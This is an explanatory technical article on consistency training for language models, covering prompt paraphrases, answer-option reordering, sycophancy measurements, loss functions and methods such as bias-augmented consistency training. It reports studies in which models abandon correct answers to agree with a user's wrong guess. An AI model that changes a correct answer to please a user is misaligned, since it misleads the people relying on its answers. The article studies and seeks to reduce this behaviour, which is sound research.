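# Training language models for consistent internal states across prompt variants

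## Prompt variants, internal states and the aim of consistency training

A large language model is a neural network that continues a prompt by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word or word fragment is and picking one. Prompts that make the same request in different wordings or layouts are called prompt variants, and models often answer them differently. Consistency training methods penalise such differences, usually with the model's own behaviour as the target. Some methods compare only the answers, while others compare internal states, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer.

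Take a school science question in four versions:

- Plain: "Which gas do green plants take from the air to make sugar? A. Oxygen B. Nitrogen C. Carbon dioxide D. Hydrogen. Answer with a single letter only. Answer:"
- Paraphrased: "Green plants need one gas from the air in order to make sugar. Which gas is it?", with the same options and the same ending.
- Reformatted: "Choose the correct answer: A, B, C, D. Question: Which gas do green plants take from the air to make sugar?", then the options, then "Correct answer letter:".
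- With a user's wrong guess: "I think the answer is B.", followed by the plain version.

The right answer is C in every version. The reformatted version follows a template in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), and the version with the guess follows the layout in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). A model that picks C for the plain version can pick something else for any of the others, and when it gets the version with the guess wrong, it usually picks B. How often a model switches answers depends on the model and the kind of change to the prompt.

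Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested more than twenty models on paraphrased benchmark questions. Most of the models were open-weight, and the newer ones included GPT-5.4 mini. One model rewrote each question, and the researchers kept the rewrites that other models judged equivalent. Every model tested got the same set, typically seven to ten wordings per question. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, the median model got 37% of the questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. On two mathematics tests and a test of tool use, the figure was 20 to 24%. Some of this could be noise, since a model can also contradict itself when given the identical prompt twice. A smaller study of four models measured both effects. On one benchmark, two samples from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and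 17.2% of the time with different wordings. Answers disagreed more across wordings than across repeated samples in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

Reordering the answer options can change a model's answer even when every word stays the same. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) rotated the options and counted a question as unstable if the chosen option changed under any rotation. On MMLU, 22.5% of questions were unstable for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, though both models scored above 80%. On ARC-Challenge, which has easier science questions, the rates were 8.4% and 6.1%. Average accuracy can miss such changes. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) reports that swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" left accuracy almost unchanged on every model, yet around fifty answers changed on each, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

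Adding a user's wrong guess to the prompt tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view even when it is wrong. Yao and colleagues put "I think the answer is" and a wrong letter before MMLU questions. Open models of seven to eight billion parameters, post-trained as assistants, followed the guess on 12 to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, also found wide differences among commercial models. They had eleven models judge short moral scenarios, then had the user state the opposite opinion. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in a control without the user's opinion, while Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdicts more often. Moral verdicts have no answer key, so this measures changes in verdict rather than lost accuracy. Most of the paraphrase and option-order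 figures come from small or mid-sized models and are not reliable estimates for the strongest systems of late 2026.

### From a prompt to the next token

Before a prompt reaches the model, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. This step doesn't depend on meaning, so, as Tran explains, an edit that a reader hardly notices can produce a quite different input: a typo splits a familiar word into rare fragments, a doubled space lengthens the sequence, and a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin "a" has a different code.

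An embedding layer then turns each token number into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. From there on the model carries one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Its layers act on the stream one after another, and every layer adds its output to what is already there:

$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + u_\ell(h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t})$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at position $t$ when it enters layer $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ is what the layer computes. Attention is the part of that computation that brings in information from other positions, and the rest works on each position separately. An internal state is a set of these activations at a stated layer and token position. The position alone is not enough because it holds different information at different layers.

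The state $h_{\ell+1,t}$ depends only on positions up to $t$, because the attention mask blocks later positions. A guess placed before the question can therefore alter the state at every token of the question, while the same guess placed after the question can alter only the states that follow it.

In the last step, an output layer converts the final state at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary (Liu and Chu, 2026, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*). The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. In the plain version, the last position is at the end of "Answer:", and the relevant probabilities are those of the tokens A, B, C and D.

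Yao and colleagues use these probabilities to break a changed answer into two quantities, a gap and a push. The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one on the plain prompt, $\log p(\text{own}) - \log p(\text{suggested})$. The push is how much the user's guess shrinks that lead. The suggested answer can become the model's top answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.70 and B a probability of 0.10. The gap is $\ln 7$, about 1.95, so a push of 2 is just enough to put B ahead of C.

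In their data, the push from the user's claim differed by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers within one model, whereas the answer's lead grew several-fold. Post-training widened these leads, so assistants changed their answers less often than the base models they came from, even though the user's claim influenced them no less. If another training method also leads to fewer changed answers, the user's claim may have lost influence, or the answers may just have larger leads.

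### Losses, adapters and distances

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on an existing model with a smaller, chosen dataset. Researchers often fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weight matrix and learn a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025), for example, used LoRA to fine-tune three small open models on questions and their paraphrases.

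Four measures of disagreement recur. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the target tokens, so it is low when the model gives the desired text a high probability. If the target is a probability distribution $q$, cross-entropy becomes $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when they are equal, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. For internal states, the usual measures are L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between two vectors, and cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them and ignores their lengths. When both vectors have length one, each measure determines the other, because the L2 distance equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$.

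### The general objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write consistency training in one line:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t_1,t_2}\big[d\big(f(x,t_1),\,f(x,t_2)\big)\big]$$

For each request $x$, consistency training draws two perturbations, $t_1$ and $t_2$. Both might be paraphrases, or one might leave the request unchanged while the other adds a guess at the answer. The method runs the model on both versions, extracts the quantity to be matched, $f$, from each run, and measures the disagreement, $d$. The loss is the average disagreement over many requests. It doesn't depend on the correct answer, so two identical wrong answers add nothing to it. Methods differ almost entirely in their choice of perturbations, $f$ and $d$.

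Researchers must choose the perturbations, which determine the prompts that the model is trained to treat alike. Training only on paraphrases does not train the model to disregard a user's guess, and training only on prompts with added guesses may do little to make it consistent when answer options are reordered.

Researchers must also choose what to match across prompts. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, matches answers. It samples a response to the prompt without the added cue (the clean prompt) and fine-tunes the model to give the same response to the prompt with the cue (the wrapped prompt). Activation consistency training (ACT), from Irpan and colleagues in 2025, matches the residual stream on the two prompts. A third option is to match a behaviour rate, such as how often the model sides with the user over many samples, which lets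 individual answers vary.

The target mostly determines the distance measure, which is cross-entropy for text, KL divergence for distributions, and L2 or cosine distance for vectors. Internal states are harder to compare than answers because two paraphrases rarely contain the same number of tokens, so their positions do not line up.

The last choice is which prompt's result to use as the reference. The formula is symmetric, but BCT and ACT hold the clean prompt's result fixed and move only the wrapped prompt's result toward it. When the wrapper adds a wrong guess, the clean prompt is the obvious reference because it lacks that interference. When the variants are paraphrases, none is the obvious reference, so the designer either picks one wording as canonical or moves the results for all of them toward each other. A fixed reference also transfers errors, so if the model is wrong on the clean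 prompt, BCT trains it to be wrong on the wrapped one too.

### Origins in image and text classification

The idea is older than chat assistants. It grew up in semi-supervised learning, where a classifier has few labelled examples and a great many unlabelled ones. Early methods added small random noise to an unlabelled input, or to the network's hidden states, and penalised the classifier if its prediction changed. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, replaced the noise with realistic changes. For images they applied standard picture edits, chosen at random. For text they translated a sentence from English into French and back, which yields a paraphrase. Their loss has two parts:

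$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in L}\big[-\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in U}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(y\mid x),\,p_\theta(y\mid\hat{x})\big)\big]$$

The left part is ordinary supervised training on the labelled set $L$, with $y^*$ as the correct label. The right part takes an unlabelled example $x$ and an altered copy $\hat{x}$, and uses cross-entropy (CE) to pull the prediction on the copy toward the prediction on the original. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in most experiments. The symbol $\tilde\theta$ marks a frozen copy of the current weights, so the prediction on the original is a fixed target and gradients flow only through the prediction on the altered copy. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) writes the right part as a KL divergence, which trains the network identically because, with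 a frozen target, it differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant.

On IMDb film reviews, consistency training with 20 labelled examples plus unlabelled text gave an error rate of 4.2%, lower than the best earlier model, which used 25,000 labelled examples. Xie and colleagues explain this with a graph in which a line connects two inputs if one of the alterations can turn the first into the second. Consistency training spreads a known label along these lines, so one labelled example can serve a whole connected region. Richer alterations connect more inputs, which makes the regions fewer and larger. This explanation depends on the assumption that no alteration changes the true label. If one does, it connects inputs from different classes, and training spreads the wrong label between them.

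From about 2022, researchers applied the method to language model prompts. Unlike a film-review classifier, which chooses between two labels, a language model produces open-ended text for which there may be no reference answer, so researchers used the model's own response or internal state as the target. Translating a review into French and back seldom makes a positive review negative, but it is often much less clear whether a change to a prompt leaves the appropriate response the same.

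### Properties that only a comparison can reveal

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest argument for this kind of training. Standard objectives score one input and one output at a time. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a given response to a given prompt, and reinforcement learning rewards each response separately. But many properties people want from a model are relations between responses. For example, a sycophantic answer can look reasonable by itself, and the fault becomes visible only when it is compared with the answer the same model gives to a user with the opposite view.

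They therefore score sets of prompts and responses together, with a consistency function

$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_{1:n}) \to S(y_{1:n})\big] - 1$$

$R$ is a relation among the prompts $x$, and $S$ is a relation among the responses $y$. The function is 0 if the responses satisfy $S$ whenever the prompts satisfy $R$, and −1 otherwise. For sycophancy, $R$ holds when two prompts mean the same but reveal different user preferences, and $S$ holds when the two answers mean the same. This is invariance, where changing the input should not change the output. Other choices of $S$ cover equivariance, where the output should change in a matching way. For example, a model that learns that a statement is true should start calling contradictory statements false.

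Pres and colleagues distinguish three ways to impose such a constraint. A hard constraint admits only models that satisfy it exactly. Gradient training can rarely enforce that, so in practice developers sample several responses at inference time and discard the inconsistent ones. A soft constraint adds the average of $\phi$, weighted by $\lambda$, to the ordinary training objective, and reinforcement learning can then use consistency as a reward. Posterior regularisation looks for the nearest distribution of responses that satisfies the constraint and moves the model toward it. The common shortcut is to generate responses, keep the consistent ones and fine-tune on those. BCT is close to this third method and treats the response to the clean prompt as the consistent one.

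All three keep an ordinary training term beside the consistency term because $\phi$ rewards only agreement, and a model that gives the same evasive reply to every prompt is perfectly consistent. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues suggest either training for helpfulness at the same time or adding a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The labelled examples in Xie and colleagues' loss served the same purpose.

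One objection is that the framework only moves the difficulty from specifying good behaviour to specifying $R$ and $S$. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two responses agree is easier than writing the right response, and that language models can do much of the checking. This reply is convincing for $S$ but weaker for $R$, as a training pair from Africa and Mani illustrates. In the clean prompt, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. The wrapped prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. The pair was meant to curb reckless financial advice in a model that had learned to give it, but a competent adviser might well answer the two users differently, and training on the pair teaches the model to disregard the second user's stated willingness to take risks.

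## Which prompts should count as the same request

Before consistency training starts, someone has to decide which prompts a model ought to treat alike. For this purpose two prompts are equivalent if the correct response is the same for both. Many requests have no single correct response, and then the same range of responses has to be correct, in the same proportions where proportions matter. "Suggest a name for a grey cat" and "What could I call my grey cat?" are equivalent even if a model replies Smoky to one and Ash to the other. Two ways of asking for a coin flip are equivalent if heads should come up half the time in both. With $C(x)$ for the correct distribution over responses to prompt $x$, the condition is

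$$C(x_1) = C(x_2)$$

Whether two prompts are equivalent does not depend on the model. A model may answer equivalent prompts differently, and consistency training should correct this. However, the training can also cause the model to wrongly give identical answers to prompts that are not equivalent.

### Wording, meaning and task

Similar wording is a poor test of whether two prompts make the same request. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as texts that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" gives the same advice as "Do not postpone what you seek to do" with no words in common, whereas deleting "not" from the longer sentence reverses its meaning.

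Literal meaning is a better guide, though it fails in both directions. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a check of reworded answer options in which a model had changed "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but the question was "Which two terms are used to describe weather?", and both annotators objected that it calls for two terms. Conversely, adding "My sister is at work today" to an arithmetic problem changes its literal meaning but not its answer.

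Whether two prompts count as the same request depends largely on the task. Wahle notes that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are close to equivalent in many settings. Either will do for someone who wants a get-well card, but for a question about a safe dose of medicine, the breed matters because it gives a rough idea of the dog's weight. Tone also matters for some tasks and not others. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a model rewrite factual and mathematical questions in formal, casual, polite, confident and other tones. Changing the tone of a sum doesn't change its answer. But if the user wants a letter to a landlord, a chatty request is weak evidence that a chatty letter would suit, and training a writing assistant to treat tone variants as the same request would teach it to ignore that evidence.

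The definition needs care when responses are short. "What is 2 + 2?" and "How many legs does a horse have?" satisfy it if the response is a bare number. Matching the answers is harmless because both should be 4, but matching the internal states would be a mistake because the model needs different states to handle a follow-up such as "Explain why". A stricter condition for states is that the prompts stay equivalent whatever text comes next. No two wordings strictly meet this condition, since the next message could be "Repeat my question word for word". The model has to keep some record of the wording, so a method that matches internal states can reasonably require agreement only at some layers and positions, or only approximately.

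### Kinds of change, from layout to stated purpose

The table lists common changes, roughly from the least to the most likely to alter the correct response.

| Change to the prompt | What the correct response usually does | A request for which this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, line breaks, capitals | Stays the same | "Fix the indentation in this Python script" |
| Synonyms | Stays the same | "Where does the word 'purchase' come from?" |
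| Full paraphrase | Stays the same | "Count the words in this message" |
| Order of answer options | Names the same option by its new letter | A question with the option "Both A and B" |
| Translation | Gives the same content in the new language | "What number do I call for an ambulance?" |
| User's stated opinion | Stays the same on settled facts | "Write the best objection to my view" |
| User's purpose or persona | Often changes | "What is 17 × 24?" |

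The first five changes express the same request in another form, but they risk losing or altering part of it. A stated opinion or purpose adds information, so it matters whether that information is relevant to the answer.

Layout changes are the easiest to check, because a program can both make and verify them. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, used a script to reorder sentences, break the text into bullet points or insert an irrelevant sentence, and then confirmed that every number, unit and question word was still there. For paraphrases and synonyms, they had Qwen2.5 3B write the variants and Qwen2.5 7B judge whether correct solutions would still reach the same answer. They tested ten models on mathematics and multi-document questions, in 68 combinations of model, benchmark and set-up. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than the scripted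 changes did, even after matching for the amount of edited text. The gap was 11.1 points when the tested Qwen models were excluded.

Zhang and Guo conclude that models are more sensitive to changes in the words that carry meaning than to changes in presentation. They may well be right, but faulty variants could account for part of the gap. A script that reorders whole sentences will rarely change the meaning of a problem, but a three-billion-parameter model rewording it easily can, and the judge was not much larger.

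When answer options are reordered, the target should be equivariance rather than invariance. Pres and colleagues define invariance under a transformation $g$ as $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, and equivariance as $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$, where $g'$ is the matching transformation of the output. The question about the gas that plants use, for example, has options A. Oxygen, B. Nitrogen, C. Carbon dioxide and D. Hydrogen. Moving hydrogen to the front shifts every other option down one place, so the correct letter changes from C to D. Here $g$ reorders the options and $g'$ changes the letter. A loss that favours the same letter in both orders would train the model to answer C, which now stands for nitrogen.

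When two prompts list the same four answer options in different orders, training can compare the text of the chosen options instead of their letters, which makes invariance the right target. It can also put the four probabilities into matching order before computing the KL divergence. Neither method makes invariance the right target for the internal state at the last position. The output layer computes the letter from that state, so the state has to differ between the two orders.

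Translation also calls for equivariance when the reply is in words, since a question in French should normally get an answer in French. The language of a prompt can also unintentionally indicate where the user is. For example, someone who asks in French for the ambulance number is more likely to need 15 (France) than 999 (the UK).

A persona or stated purpose should change the response to some requests but not others. Role-play should change a bedtime story, but it should not get the model to give bomb-making instructions it would otherwise refuse to give. A user who claims to be a nurse might reasonably get a more technical answer about a drug. Whether the model should also give that user information it withholds from others depends on how far the developer trusts a claim that nobody can check.

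### Two training pairs that are only partly equivalent

In the savings pair from Africa and Mani, the wrapped prompt adds "I'm willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns" to a question about a small emergency fund. A sensible answer to the clean prompt is to leave the money in the savings account, because an emergency fund has to be available at short notice and at full value. The main recommendation should stay the same for the wrapped prompt, since the user's willingness to take risks doesn't change those requirements. The rest of the response should change to explain why this money is unsuitable for risky investments and to adjust the advice about any money beyond the fund.

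The same sentence matters more for other questions. Africa and Mani appended it throughout a set of 6,000 paired examples on personal finance. Tolerance for risk is among the first things an adviser would ask about when helping someone divide retirement savings between shares and bonds, so the two prompts have different correct answers. Training on the set made the models they had deliberately made reckless misbehave less often, but such a set would mix good and bad examples of invariance if used to train an ordinary assistant.

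Their arithmetic pair differs in what the user wants done. The clean prompt is a request to find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 with the Euclidean algorithm, which repeats a division until nothing is left over and returns the last nonzero remainder:

$$56 = 2 \times 21 + 14, \qquad 21 = 1 \times 14 + 7, \qquad 14 = 2 \times 7 + 0$$

The clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor, and the answer is 7. In the wrapped prompt, the user proposes 14, the remainder when 56 is divided by 21, and asks if that is right. The answer is still 7, but a good tutor would now tell the user that 14 is wrong, confirm that the division was correct, and point out that the user stopped too soon. BCT instead trains the model to give its clean-prompt response, a worked solution that ends in 7 and never mentions the user's attempt. That is far better than agreeing with 14, but less helpful than the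 tutor's reply.

The mismatch shrinks if a program extracts the final number from each response and the loss compares only those numbers. Alternatively, the clean prompt could be "Is 14 the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21?" The correct reply to both prompts then begins with "no", and the main remaining difference is the user's stated belief and the reasoning behind it.

### A user's suggestion as evidence

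Even this improved pair rests on the assumption that the user's belief should not affect the answer, which Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) question in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* A useful model has to revise its answers when the prompt contains new information, such as a document that corrects an outdated fact. They call this in-context updating and treat a user's claim as another piece of information. On their account, sycophancy about facts is updating by too much, because the model gives an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves. Whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time, so a model can be right to follow good evidence that happens to point to a wrong answer.

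Shapira and colleagues tested the usual explanation of sycophancy, that models seek the user's approval, on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. If approval-seeking fully explained sycophancy, the user's opinion should sway models more than anyone else's, and it should matter whether the user will see the reply. The researchers took questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that a model had answered correctly, and added a sentence in favour of a wrong option. To make the suggestion tempting, they picked the wrong option that another model rated most plausible.

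- When they attributed the claim to a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool, models adopted it far more often than when the user made it. The user had somewhat more influence than an unnamed acquaintance.
- When they described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, models followed it more often the higher the figure.
- When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source.
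- When they told the model that only a private grader would see its answer, the user's claim had about as much influence as when the user would see it. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see what.

Most of this fits the evidence account well. The user's advantage over an acquaintance is harder to explain, since neither offers any support, although a first-hand statement is arguably slightly better evidence than hearsay.

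A model can score low on sycophancy because it sticks to its answers whoever contradicts it. Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and paired them with a correct suggestion, so that half of the suggestions were worth following. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. System prompts that warned against deferring to the user also made models less willing to follow other sources, and the two drops correlated at 0.87 across the four models. Training pairs that teach a model to disregard every added claim could also produce a model that resists correction from any source.

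A user's guess is usually not good evidence, because people often ask about things they don't know, and "I think the answer is B" comes without a reason or a track record. Shapira and colleagues agree, so they call the user's influence excessive. They leave open how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise should get, since that depends on the system's role and the stakes.

### How far an answer should move

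Bayes' rule gives a standard for simple cases. Return to the model that gives C a probability of 0.70, and suppose it gives A, B and D 0.10 each. The user says B. Assume that users like this one are right with probability $r$, whichever option is correct, and that their mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. They then say B with probability $r$ if B is correct and $(1-r)/3$ if C is correct, so the new odds are

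$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{user says B})}{P(C \mid \text{user says B})} = \frac{0.10}{0.70} \times \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

| User's accuracy $r$ | Factor $3r/(1-r)$ | New probability of B | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (pure guessing) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

The answer should change only if the user's accuracy exceeds 0.70, the model's probability for C. The threshold equals the model's probability for C whenever the model spreads its remaining probability evenly. A model that gives C 0.99 should therefore keep its answer even when an expert who is right 90% of the time disagrees, though its confidence should fall to 0.91. In Yao and colleagues' terms, the justified push is the logarithm of the factor. For a user who is right 40% of the time, it is about 0.69, well below the gap of 1.95.

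Real users' mistakes aren't spread evenly across the wrong options. Suppose B is a tempting error that attracts two thirds of the wrong answers. Users with an accuracy of 0.40 then say B with probability 0.40 if B is correct, and with probability 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 if C is correct. The factor is 1, so the suggestion provides no evidence. The tests by Shapira and colleagues resemble this case because the suggested answer was the most plausible wrong option.

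When a weakly informed user suggests a different answer, the model should still choose the same letter, so training for the same letter is right. The probabilities should still shift a little. A KL loss on the probabilities, or an L2 loss on the final state, reaches zero only if nothing shifts, which is strictly correct only for a factor of 1. In a real conversation nobody knows $r$, so Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates, not as a description of how models make them.

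A developer may still want full invariance, even when the user's guess is informative. Someone who already believes B and wants a second opinion needs to know what the model would say independently. If the model blends the guess into its answer, the user counts that guess twice. An assistant in this role should therefore give the same response with or without the guess.

### How researchers make and check variants

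Language models write most paraphrase sets. Choi built one, RoParQ, from four multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Of about 142,000 questions, Choi kept the roughly 31,600 that had no accompanying passage, had no blank to fill in, and were at least ten words and at most three sentences long. Very short questions are hard to reword without changing their meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each rewrote every remaining question. Their prompts included the options and the correct answer, with instructions not to change either.

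Llama 3.1 8B then answered all three wordings, each with the options in eight random orders. A wording passed if all eight answers were correct. Choi kept the 10,274 questions for which one or two of the three wordings passed, because the model is inconsistent on them.

Choi reports no human check of the paraphrases, but Llama's accuracy before this last selection gives indirect evidence of their quality. On general knowledge, Llama scored 78.5% on the original questions, 77.0% on Gemini's versions and 79.2% on Claude's, so most of the rewrites were probably sound. On mathematics, it scored 59.7%, 53.8% and 58.2%, so some of Gemini's rewrites must have been harder to follow or wrong. The selection may then have raised the share of faulty paraphrases, since one that changes a question's meaning tends to produce the mixture of passes and failures that Choi was looking for. If 5% of the 31,600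 questions had such a paraphrase and the selection kept 60% of those, compared with 32.5% of all questions, about 9% of the final set would be faulty.

Faghih and colleagues measured error rates. GPT-4.1 mini wrote their paraphrases, and a filter removed any that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then checked whether the meaning was the same, and a smaller model tested whether each version implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this procedure on 98.0% and 96.9% of pairs from two sets of factual questions, 94.6% from a set of competition mathematics, and 92.4% from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Requiring a second, stronger model to approve each paraphrase raised agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7%.

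Each GSM8K question had about eight paraphrases, so with a 7.6% error rate per pair and independent errors, 47% of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. The real share is likely lower because errors probably cluster on ambiguous questions, but a measure that counts any disagreement within a set is still vulnerable to these errors.

Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions held when GPT-5 also had to approve the paraphrases. This is clearly true for weaker models such as Llama 3 8B, whose answer to the original wording differed from its most common answer across wordings on 13.7% of GSM8K questions before the stricter filter and 13.1% after. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and for GPT-4.1 mini from 2.7% to 1.4%. These drops amount to only a dozen or so questions each, but they suggest that bad paraphrases could cause a good part of the inconsistency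 left in a strong model.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) lists typical faults in its instructions to native-speaking validators, including a flipped negation, a changed number or name, a reversed comparison, and a swapped subject and object. Simple code can find some of these. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a program rejected any paraphrase of a mathematics problem if its numbers did not match the original. That check would still miss a swapped subject and object, such as "Ben gives Ann three apples" in place of "Ann gives Ben three apples."

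Model judges can catch such a swap, but they are often too lenient about clarity. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that they often accepted rewrites so long or abstract that they read like riddles. It addressed this by making the judging prompt stricter, accepting only rewrites with the top score, and filtering out those too far from the original in meaning. People can check only samples of the largest sets, such as the one in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which has five paraphrases for each of nearly 54,000 questions.

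For opinions and personas, researchers mostly use templates, which add a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and leave the question unchanged. The two prompts can still be wrongly labeled as the same request, as some of the finance pairs are, when the added sentence matters to the answer. Training on such a pair makes the model lose a distinction it needs. Paraphrase filters don't solve this. The judging prompt of Faghih and colleagues rules out any added constraint, so it would exclude the risk-tolerance sentence along with many harmless additions. A better test is whether a competent person would answer the two prompts differently. Zhang and Guo's judge applied a similar test to their paraphrases, but it relied on a reference answer, which a request for financial advice doesn't have.

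## Training a model to give the same answer

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is ordinary fine-tuning on specially built examples. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, designed it to stop cues such as a user's guess from changing a model's step-by-step reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a response to each clean prompt from the model that is about to be trained.
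2. Add the cue to the prompt, for instance a sentence in which the user suggests an answer.
3. Attach the sampled response, unchanged, to the wrapped prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs with cross-entropy, mixed with general requests and the model's own responses to them.

Chua and colleagues picked the suggested option at random, so the user was sometimes right. If the suggestion had always differed from the target, the model could have lowered its loss by learning to avoid whatever option the user suggested.

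### One training example

In the plant question, the clean prompt gives C a probability of 0.70 and each other option 0.10, so one sample will usually be C. The wrapped prompt begins with "I think the answer is B". If this raises B's logit by 2, B has a probability of 0.45, C has 0.43, and A and D have 0.06 each. If the sample from the clean prompt is C, the training example is the wrapped prompt followed by C.

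The loss on this example is $-\ln 0.43$, about 0.85. For a softmax output, the gradient for each logit is the option's current probability, minus 1 if the option is the target. The gradient is therefore -0.57 for C, 0.45 for B, and 0.06 each for A and D, so the update pushes C's logit up and the other three down. Most of the downward push falls on B, the option that the user's guess had made more likely. If the response contains reasoning, the same calculation applies to each token in turn, with the earlier tokens of the target response as context.

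### Where the loss is lowest

In 30% of cases the sampled target is A, B or D. These targets look like mistakes in the training data, but they teach the model how sure to be. Let $q$ be the distribution over responses to the clean prompt before training, and $p$ the distribution over responses to the wrapped prompt, which training changes. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y)] = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{entropy of } q} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

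The entropy of $q$ is fixed, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero and the model copies the whole clean-prompt distribution, including the 10% chance of B. In the example, the expected loss of 1.23 consists of 0.94 from entropy and 0.29 from KL divergence, and training can remove only the KL divergence.

Each clean prompt usually has only one sampled answer, so the model has to learn the distribution of answers from many similar questions. If it trains repeatedly on a small dataset, it may memorize the individual answers instead.

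Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and a majority vote over many samples both change the target by putting all of $q$ on C. The loss is then lowest when the model gives C a probability of 1 on the wrapped prompt. The model would then be more certain of C when a user suggests B than when nobody suggests anything. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar but milder effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises C's share of the targets from 70% to 94%. Chua and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged.

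A majority vote can be the better target for a question with one right answer, because it removes the model's occasional mistakes. It is a poor target for a coin flip or a request for a cat's name. It also makes the results harder to interpret. When the loss on sampled targets is at its minimum, the user's guess no longer affects the probabilities of the model's answers. With majority-vote targets, the model may switch answers less often only because its top answer has a larger probability lead over the alternatives.

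### The original experiment

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 BCT pairs and 10,000 instruction samples. The BCT questions came from three sets of science and reasoning problems. The researchers prompted for step-by-step reasoning in half of the pairs and for the answer alone in the other half. They used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, added a negated version ("I don't think the answer is..."), and varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt, to keep the model from learning one fixed sentence. BCT needs the loss only on the response, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service also computed it on the prompt, so the model was also trained to predict the questions and the user's suggestions.

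Further training on a model's own outputs might reduce sycophancy even without wrapped prompts. The control was therefore a copy of the model trained on clean prompts and its own responses to them, with the same number of tokens and the same instruction data.

Their main measure, the biased reasoning rate, is the share of test questions on which the model picks a particular wrong option when the user suggests it, minus the share on which the original model picks that option without any suggestion. The subtraction removes errors the model would have made anyway. The test used 600 questions from four datasets not used in training, and the results are averages over eight fine-tuning runs.

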